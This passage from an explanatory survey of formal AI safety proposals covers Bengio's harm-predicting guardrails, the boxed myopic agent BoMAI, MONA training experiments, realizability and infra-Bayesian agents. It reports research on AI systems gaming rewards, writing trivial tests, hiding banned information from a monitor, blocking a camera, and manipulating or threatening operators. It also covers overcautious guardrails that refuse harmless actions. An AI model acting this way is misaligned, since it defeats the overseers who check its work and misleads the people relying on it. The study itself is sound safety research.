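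A small α also makes the guardrail refuse harmless actions, because it lets in false models like those behind the precedent theorem, which fit all the evidence so far but predict harm the first time somebody opens valve 7. If the true model has a weight of 0.5 and such a model takes 20 more bits to describe, an α of 10⁻⁷ is small enough to include the false model. Bengio and colleagues leave how to limit this overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

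The designers can't simply pick a larger α, because they don't know w(μ). If they overestimate it, the true model may drop out of the top set without anyone noticing. They also have to approximate the posterior and, every time the agent proposes an action, search it for the plausible model that assigns the highest probability to harm. If a neural network does this, the agent may find actions that exploit the network's errors. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes an exact predictor.

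### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and others made the predictor part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. As a guardrail, it could check the actions of other AI systems, including powerful agents. They added a rule that lets the guardrail refuse to answer questions with a nearly impossible premise, where conditional probabilities become unreliable.

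A predictor with its own goals would be a poor guardrail, because it could report a low probability of harm for plans it favoured. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to prevent such goals from arising. The training data record most text as claims that somebody made and keep these separate from direct observations, so the predictor learns to explain why people say things rather than to imitate them. The predictor can predict the effects of its own answers, but its training never rewards it for causing one effect rather than another.

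Their guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent, on the assumption that silence is safe. It measures the increase in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts about as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.33, since both roughly double the odds.

This guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability, which approximates the average over world-models, so in the valve example it would start from 0.035 instead of 0.2. The designers have to choose a strict threshold to allow for errors. The safety result is also relative to the ideal posterior. If the data contain no evidence of a danger, a predictor that matches this posterior will miss it.

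Small increases can also add up here. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases accumulate, 1,000 answers raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore make it a separate assumption that an ideal predictor with this guardrail would be safe over its whole period of use. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

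Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, after the guardrail has checked them, still raise the log-odds of harm by more than the designers allow. It groups predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the predictors are random, and let K be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. Then

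probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ K · R.

If R is one in a million and K is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The proof only averages over the groups, so the argument depends on K and R being small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

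The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that can harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network that hasn't learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmful could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. The share of predictors making them all would then be closer to 1 per cent than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

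The designers must still specify the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand an agent searching for its loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor isn't trained to satisfy it. This is reasonable for a system that only answers questions. But if the guardrail is checking an agent that seeks reward, the agent has a reason to look for harmful plans that the definition leaves out. The theorem also doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the predictor.

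## Removing the agent's reason to influence the outside world

A guardrail can block a harmful plan, but the agent may still have a reason to look for another, so designers can also try to remove that reason. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that should have no use for power over the outside world. It is myopic because it divides its life into episodes and counts only the rewards of the present one.

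### A room with one door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks, since the operator is not a safety measure. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the remaining steps of the episode pass immediately with a reward of 0 before the door opens. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

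If an episode has m steps, BoMAI maximises

E( r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ ).

BoMAI maximises only the sum of its rewards in the current episode. It cannot change the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given all of those rewards. Cohen and Hutter argue that a long-sighted agent may gain by taking control of its reward, but BoMAI would get that control too late to increase the sum.

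Suppose an episode has ten steps and ordinary work earns the agent 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. The agent could instead spend the episode persuading the operator to run an errand that might give the agent control of its future rewards. This would earn only 5 in the present episode, but it has a 1 in 10 chance of raising the reward in every later episode to the maximum of 10. Otherwise, the agent still earns 8 in each later episode.

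| Rewards the agent counts | Ordinary work | Errand |
|---|---|---|
| Present episode only | 8 | 5 |
| Present episode and 100 later ones | 808 | 825 |

The errand gains an average of 0.2 reward in each later episode, so it makes up for the lost reward after 15 of them. An agent that counts more than 15 later episodes prefers the errand. BoMAI prefers ordinary work even if the errand is certain to succeed.

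BoMAI is only indifferent to the outside world and does not aim to protect it. If the errand did not reduce reward in the present episode, the two plans would tie at 8, and Cohen and colleagues let the agent break ties arbitrarily.

### Rewards stored in silicon

The agent acts on its beliefs about its rewards, and those beliefs could be false. The computer stores the operator's rewards in its memory, which somebody could later alter. Cohen and colleagues compare two world-models, one in which the reward is the number the operator gives and another in which it is the number the computer has stored. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well.

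Under the second model, the errand can increase the agent's reward within the current episode. If the agent gives it a 0.9 chance of leading somebody to overwrite all ten stored rewards with 1s, the errand's expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, which is more than 8.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model and plans only with that one, so its safety depends on which model it picks. A model is "benign" if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the current episode. The designers therefore need a prior that favours benign models.

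### Penalising memory

Each world-model in BoMAI's class is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but its working memory is a tape of only ℓ cells. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot output anything. The model's prior weight includes a factor φ^ℓ, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

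A benign model only has to simulate the room during an episode. It can leave the outside world frozen and compute what happened there after the episode ends. A malign model has to compute how an action changes the outside world, and how that change affects the reward, before it outputs the reward. It therefore needs space on the short tape to simulate part of the outside world.

For example, suppose a benign model needs 1,000 cells, a malign one needs 1,020, and their weights are otherwise equal. The benign model starts with about a million times the weight of the malign one if φ = 0.5, and 10²⁰ times if φ = 0.1. Evidence doesn't change this ratio while the two models make the same predictions.

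A machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states, S, is equivalent to adding one cell. Cohen and colleagues therefore measure memory as ℓ + log₂ S in their 2021 extension.

### The theorems on performance and indifference

BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses every action in an exploratory episode. Before each episode, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn, about both the world and the mentor's policy, from letting the mentor act. It explores with probability

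p = min( 1, η · expected information gain ),

where η is a constant. Inq, the strongly optimal agent described earlier, uses a similar measure but carries out its own experiments.

The first theorem limits exploration. The expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most

η · H / ( w(πᵐ) · w(μ) ),

where H is the entropy of the prior, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty, and w(πᵐ) and w(μ) are the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. The agent expects to learn at least p²/η in each episode and, like Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. The probability of exploring therefore tends to 0, though exploratory episodes may never stop altogether.

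A second theorem states that, with probability 1, there is a point after which BoMAI's expected reward per episode never falls below the mentor's by more than a given margin, however small. The comparison starts from the agent's own history, so it has the weakness that Plaut and colleagues found in the 2020 pessimistic agent's guarantee. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far surpass its mentor, because they doubt that any person learns everything they could from their observations.

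The theorem on indifference relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any malign model whose predictions are accurate enough under the agent's policy needs more memory than the true environment. Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every episode from some point on approaches 1 as φ approaches 0.

Suppose φ is so small that the true environment's starting weight is more than 1,000 times the combined starting weight of all models that use more memory. The chance that those models keep returning to first place forever is then below 1 in 1,000. If they don't, then from some point on, the model in first place uses no more memory than the true environment. Its predictions for the agent's own policy also become accurate, so by the assumption it must be benign.

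A small φ makes learning slower, at least judging by the proven bound on exploration, which is inversely proportional to the true environment's prior weight. If that environment needs 1,000 cells, its weight is at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ for φ = 0.5 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for φ = 0.1. The resulting bound is too large to be useful in practice, and a real room with a person in it would need far more than 1,000 cells.

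### Does a malign model need more memory?

Nobody has proved the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs. For each of ten simulated tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median, and used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory. The widths ranged from 8, for a pendulum described by three numbers, to 1,600, for a walking robot described by 24 numbers.

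The trend fits the assumption, but another walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed a width of only 400. The required width therefore seems to depend on a task's difficulty as well as its size. Cohen and colleagues present the data only to show that the assumption can be tested. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

Even that comparison would be incomplete, because the assumption compares malign models that are nearly accurate with a true environment that is exactly accurate. A malign model might save a few cells by describing the room slightly less precisely, and use them for a crude rule about which errands lead to higher rewards. The assumption implies that such savings become too small once the model is accurate enough. This is plausible, but the whole safety result depends on it.

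### Trouble before the limit

The theorem gives no date by which the agent becomes indifferent. Cohen's 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* offered prizes for good objections, and one commenter pointed out that a bad model could cause trouble any finite number of times without contradicting the theorem, provided nothing irreversible happened. The post described an earlier version of BoMAI, which had special measures against models in which stored rewards count. Another objection was that such a result may not need these measures, because a model loses weight every time it leads the agent to attempt tampering and the attempt fails, so this can happen only finitely often. Cohen replied that his proof makes the agent's predictions about unsafe plans safe without anyone having to test those plans.

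Cohen suspects that the agent would be unambitious for its whole life. It could learn from early episodes led by the mentor that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. But this would not rule out the model in which stored rewards count, because that model also predicts rewards of 0 after the door opens, unless somebody later changes them.

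An earlier version of BoMAI shows how far behaviour before the limit can depart from the intended design. Its prior penalised computing time, whereas the published version penalises memory. Paul Christiano noticed that a model could avoid the time penalty by calculating its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table. This would add only a few bits to the model's description, so the penalty would have no effect until after an extremely large number of episodes.

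### The seal and the operator

The room must really be sealed for the agent to have no use for the outside world. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between adjacent boxes and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. They consider this setup less dangerous than coal mining and affordable for a nation or a large company.

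The hardest leak to close is sound travelling through the glass box's supports. Cohen and colleagues suggest cancelling the sound and masking the rest with random noise, but they do not solve the engineering. Their argument also covers only the known ways for information to travel. One commenter on the forum post doubted that a door with a kill switch could contain a superintelligent system, and Cohen agreed that the setup is unsafe if the box is not secure.

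BoMAI has an incentive to manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, and the effects may last after the operator leaves the box, even if the box itself is perfect. Wei Dai worried that BoMAI might persuade the operator of a world view that called for generosity towards the agent, and that the operator would then spread this view. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely, because the agent would not be selecting ideas for their effects outside the box. He suggested adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Wei Dai objected that repeatedly blocking one form of manipulation and trying again gives the system more chances to find a catastrophic one.

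The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, since the agent can act outside only through the operator. This works if the operator knows which actions to avoid. But if the operator could cause the damage unknowingly, they would have to avoid acting on anything they learned in the room, which would make the episode pointless.

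### Work that outlasts the episode

BoMAI's operator has to judge an answer before anyone can try it. For example, a cancer researcher who asks for a research proposal has to reward it for how convincing it is. Christiano objected that the system gives answers that look good to a person, which may not be good answers. Another commenter imagined asking whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If they do, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end its rewards.

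Cohen would let the researcher test the proposal in the outside world and come back better informed. The researcher could also ask in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal. But someone would have to act on a possibly misleading answer to find out whether the answer was good.

The 2021 extension by Cohen and colleagues describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator talks to the agent and then states a probability for some event. Instead of an ordinary reward, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happened. The agent predicts outcomes from a record of past events and always assumes that its own actions cannot influence those outcomes, so it sees nothing to gain from trying to change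 them.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Language models and small simulations have provided a practical test of a related idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. During training, the agent learns to choose each action for the reward

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. MONA removes that incentive even if the overseer would never notice the trick. It doesn't need a sealed room, because later rewards play no part in training the earlier action.

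In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward in the first step for valid and correct tests, and in the second for passing them. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

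The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Both methods, run five times each, kept the penalty below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA model scored roughly as high as is possible without using nationality. The ordinarily trained model exceeded that limit because it had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

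The third experiment used a small grid where an agent was meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Each block earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole. An agent that optimised one step at a time, guided by accurate approval, pushed in one block as intended. With very noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though some horizons still gave good performance without the agent obstructing the camera.

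The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, this time to influence the copy.

MONA can improve on an expert's policy, and does at least as well if the approval equals the value of letting the expert continue after the agent's action. But the agent won't learn even a brilliant plan if the overseer can't recognise it as promising. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead of MONA.

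MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could look at the tests and write code that just returned each expected answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will severely restrict systems far more capable than people.

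## When the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses

BoMAI's theorems, like most earlier ones, assume realizability, meaning the agent must start with some weight on the true environment μ. If w(μ) is 0, the lower bound δ · w(μ) on the weight of the true environment is also 0, and most of the safety proofs depend on that bound.

### What each proof loses

| Guarantee | What the hypotheses must include | What can go wrong otherwise |
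|---|---|---|
| The 2020 worst-case agent causes no unprecedented event | The true environment | The false model that deters the agent is a copy of the true environment, so it may be missing too |
| The 2020 worst-case agent matches its mentor | The true environment and the mentor's policy | The models in the top set may never become accurate |
| The cautious bound on harm | The true environment | Every model in the top set may underestimate the harm |
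| The cautious imitator | The mentor's policy | Every model in the top set may overestimate how often the mentor takes a bad action |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The true hypothesis, on a finite list | An action that passes every check may still lead into a trap |
| BoMAI becomes indifferent to the outside world | The true environment | A malign model may stay in first place |
| The Golden Handcuffs agent keeps up with its mentors | The true environment | The limit on mentor calls becomes infinite |
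| The Golden Handcuffs agent is never the first to cause a simple event | No true model, only the universal mixture | The proof still works |

Cohen and Hutter's proof of their precedent theorem uses only the ruinous copy of the true environment. A proof that summed the weights of every model's ruinous copy might work even if the true environment were not among the agent's models, much as the Golden Handcuffs proof does.

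Ebtekar and Cohen's agent stays safe when its hypotheses exclude the true world, but it may stop being useful. The limit on its mentor calls depends on the weight it gives the true world. If that weight is 0, the proof does not rule out that the agent sees a risk of loss at every step and calls its mentor forever.

A guardrail may fail less safely. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that when the true model is missing, the posterior settles on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which may predict harm poorly. Suppose a machine has a lamp that lights on half of its uses and a valve that bursts on 1 use in 100. Model A has the correct probability for the lamp but gives the valve a 0.001 chance of bursting. Model B has the correct probability for the valve but gives the lamp a 0.7 chance of lighting. A's KL divergence from the truth is about 0.014 nats per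 use, and B's is about 0.087. If the two start with equal weight, A will typically have over a million times B's weight after 200 uses. The predictor then underestimates the chance of a burst tenfold, because most of the evidence came from the lamp.

A good approximation to the truth in the hypothesis class helps, but its errors still add up. If a model with prior weight w diverges from the truth by 0.0001 nats per step, the mixture's total divergence over T steps is at most ln(1/w) + 0.0001 · T. Over a billion steps, the second term is 100,000 nats. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) discuss regret bounds with a similar term that grows linearly with time. They object that such bounds typically need a model that is nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. The states where an approximation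 breaks down are likely to be the ones that matter for a cautious agent.

### An agent inside its own world

Leike defended realizability by arguing that the class of all computable environments is large enough to contain our universe, if physics is computable. This argument fails for a universe that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is uncomputable while the environments it considers are computable, so AIXI has to be made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world.

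Any machine that somebody could build is too small to store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about the world it belongs to. Demski and Garrabrant compare a person playing a video game, who might hold the whole game in his head, with a robot that is part of the world it is trying to change, and so is smaller than that world. If the robot shares a room with a second robot of the same kind, an exact model of the room has to include the contents of both robots' memories, so it fits in one robot's memory only if those contents happen to have a short description.

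The world can also change the agent's computation. AIXI plans as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to work beside a power line that may damage its processor. A world-model can predict that reward will stop after a power surge, or that the robot's actions will no longer have any effect. But the model can't predict that the robot will start choosing badly, because world-models take actions as given. When the robot compares plans, it assumes that it will keep following whichever one it chooses.

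The obvious remedy is to let the agent reason about itself as part of the world, but its reasoning about its own choices can then lead it to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own program and searches for proofs of what follows from each choice. If it proves the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it takes the $5. The sentence is then true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic anything follows from a false premise. Löb's theorem says that if a proof of a sentence would provably make it true, then the sentence has a proof. So this sentence has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the smaller amount.

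### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct way to put AIXI into its own model. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats its history as one sequence of alternating actions and percepts (a percept is an observation and its reward). It predicts the whole sequence with a universal mixture and judges an action by the percepts the mixture predicts will follow it.

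Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two models have equal weight, and the first gives an action a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. When joint AIXI evaluates that action, it raises the first model's weight to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter call this a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges actions by what they indicate as well as by what they cause.

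Joint AIXI still doesn't satisfy realizability, because no program in the mixture generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit. They prove that for some sequence of actions the joint mixture never fully learns this rule. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the correct digit falls below a fixed level less than 1. If that level were 0.9, after 100 such steps the mixture's probability for the whole run of correct digits would be below 0.00003, and it would keep falling towards 0. AIXI's ordinary mixture can't fail this way, because it includes the copying rule with a fixed positive weight w, so its probability for the whole run never falls below w.

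No program can generate the adversary's sequence, and joint AIXI may never produce it either, so joint AIXI may still behave well in practice. Wyeth and Hutter leave this question open.

They also show that a small change prevents the failure. The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If the designers rescale them to add up to 1, the joint mixture learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem. The result also explains what went wrong with the copying rule. In the long run, the correct digit's probability was too low because the probabilities added up to less than 1, not because the rest went to the wrong digit.

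Other researchers have tried to restore realizability by changing the hypothesis class. Reflective AIXI, designed by researchers at MIRI, considers programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what such programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments in its class, so a world containing the agent can be one of its hypotheses. A program can also approximate the agent ever more closely. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but the agent still has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Self-AIXI, another variant, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, but it needs an optimal policy to be among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* motivates its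 own framework with the same failures.

### When some of the probability is missing

The probabilities AIXI assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one because some programs in its hypothesis class predict a few percepts and then run forever without predicting another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the class has to include them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask how an agent should value the part of the history that these programs leave unpredicted.

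Here a more general utility function, which gives a number to each possible history, replaces rewards. The function has to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future make less and less difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t earns 1 − 1/t, the agent always does better by waiting one more step.

Suppose the agent considers a gamble that leads to a green light with probability 0.6 and a red light with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 of the probability is missing. A history with the green light has utility 0.8, and one with the red light has utility 0.2.

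| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Calculation | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies, with utility 0 | 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Anything may happen, and the agent assumes the worst | 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.2 | 0.56 |
| The agent rescales the other probabilities | 0.54 / 0.9 | 0.60 |

An agent that can get 0.55 for certain declines the gamble if it treats the missing probability as death, but accepts it under the other two treatments. If the certain option is worth 0.58, only the agent that rescales accepts the gamble.

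Missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and they find it as natural to interpret missing probability as total ignorance. Under that interpretation, the green light has a probability of at least 0.6 and the red light at least 0.3, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how the remaining 0.1 is distributed. It therefore represents a set of distributions, in which the probability of green ranges from 0.6 to 0.7.

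The value in the second row is a Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis guarantees to a utility of at least b. In the example, a utility of at least 0.2 is certain, which contributes 0.2. Levels between 0.2 and 0.8 have a guaranteed probability of 0.6, which contributes 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, and the total is 0.56. For hypotheses of this kind, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the set.

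If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation of any history gives a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of total discounted reward then equals AIXI's ordinary value. So AIXI already assumes the worst about missing probability, even though caution was not a design goal.

The two interpretations of missing probability can lead to different choices when the lowest reward isn't 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get the lowest reward,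 1, at each step from the point where the history ends. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. Assuming the worst can therefore make an agent take more risks than expecting death would.

Negative rewards reverse the effect. If every reward is below 0, an agent that counts death as 0 has a reason to seek it, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal agents. An agent that assumes the worst counts missing probability as the lowest possible reward, so it avoids missing probability. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest a version of their agent that does this. Its world-models would predict only rewards between 0 and 1, and any undefined reward would count as −L. With L = 1,000, the agent would call its mentor if it expected about 0.2 per cent of the probability to be missing from the next step onwards.

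### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

A hypothesis that stands for a set of distributions can be true without describing everything. Appel and Kosoy build a theory of learning on this idea. An imprecise belief is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges an imprecise belief by the member with the lowest expected reward. Including the mixtures doesn't change this minimum, because a mixture of two distributions can't have a lower expected reward than both of them.

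A model M assigns to each action a an imprecise belief M(a), which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The true environment is consistent with M if, after every history and for every action a, the actual distribution of outcomes is in M(a). M is then a true model. The actual distribution can be a different member of M(a) at each step, and can depend on the agent's past actions.

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it handles, but they can't capture how people react to it. A model might include only a lower bound of 0.7 on the probability that a tray reaches the table if the robot takes the long way round. This bound holds if the probability is 0.7 on busy days and 0.95 on quiet ones, and it still holds if people learn to keep out of the robot's way.

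Let f(M, a) be the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a. The regret of a policy over T steps is

the maximum, over all environments consistent with M, of T · maxₐ f(M, a) − expected total reward.

The agent therefore has to match the best reward that M guarantees. If the long way round guarantees 0.7 per step and every other route guarantees less, the benchmark for 1,000 steps is 700. Appel and Kosoy don't use the more common benchmark, the best action in hindsight, because in some environments of this kind the unavoidable regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

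The agent has to learn which models are true. Appel and Kosoy's method for a finite list of models resembles a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever the model rules it out. The forecasts are set so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, whatever happens. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true model, its bettor would profit reliably and eventually own more than the total, which is impossible. So the forecasts must come to agree with every true model. With 1,000 models, the total forecasting error (measured by squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart distributions are) stays below about 12 with probability 0.99, however long the agent runs. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards.

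For problems with repeated episodes and finitely many states, the algorithm has regret that grows at most as the square root of the number of episodes, but it is too slow to be practical.

This weakens realizability without removing it, since the class must still contain a true model. The model in which anything may happen is always true, but it guarantees no reward and so gives a benchmark of 0. Traps also make the benchmark 0. A true model must hold after every history, including those in which the agent has already fallen into a trap where all rewards are 0. If such a trap exists and nothing resets the agent, no true model can guarantee any reward, so the agent's regret is at most 0 even if it goes straight into the trap.

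The 2020 worst-case agent also plans for the worst, but it takes the minimum over a top set of precise hypotheses, which evidence can shrink. If an action has paid off 70 per cent of the time over 1,000 steps, models with a fixed 30 per cent chance lose nearly all their weight and drop out. An imprecise hypothesis that allows anything from 30 to 70 per cent still allows 30 per cent at the next step. The top set can represent such a drop only if β is high enough to include a precise model that predicts it at a particular time. The top set is therefore better suited to a fixed world that the agent hasn't yet learned, and the imprecise hypothesis to a world that may react to the agent.

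### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making with imprecise hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent of this kind. The agent handles simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Its designers can weight its hypotheses, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, or leave them unweighted, so that only the worst one counts. The agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent in four test problems when both had the same precise hypotheses, weighted equally.

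In one experiment, agents chose between two arms of a slot machine. At every step, an unknown mechanism reset the chance of a reward to between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it earns an average of 0.3 less per step than the better arm would give, while an agent that always chooses arm 1 can earn 0.5 less. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme case, and some of them chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the experiment mainly shows that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a prior here.

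Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor predicts the agent's choice before the agent acts. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

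In the most informative experiment, which concerned traps, the agent had to learn which of two arms gave a reward with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000, which never happened in a safe world. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both which arm was better and whether the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had one only over which arm was better.

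| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate stayed at 64.5 per cent. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. The numbers are consistent with 100-step runs in which the agent learned almost immediately which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that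 arm would be the trap.

### Objections to planning for the worst

Choosing the option with the best worst case is called maximin. The last two rows of the table illustrate the usual complaint that a maximin agent gives up a large, likely gain to avoid an unlikely loss, and that good outcomes never change its choice. In the experiment with the changing slot machine, it would keep choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour on the grounds that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched.

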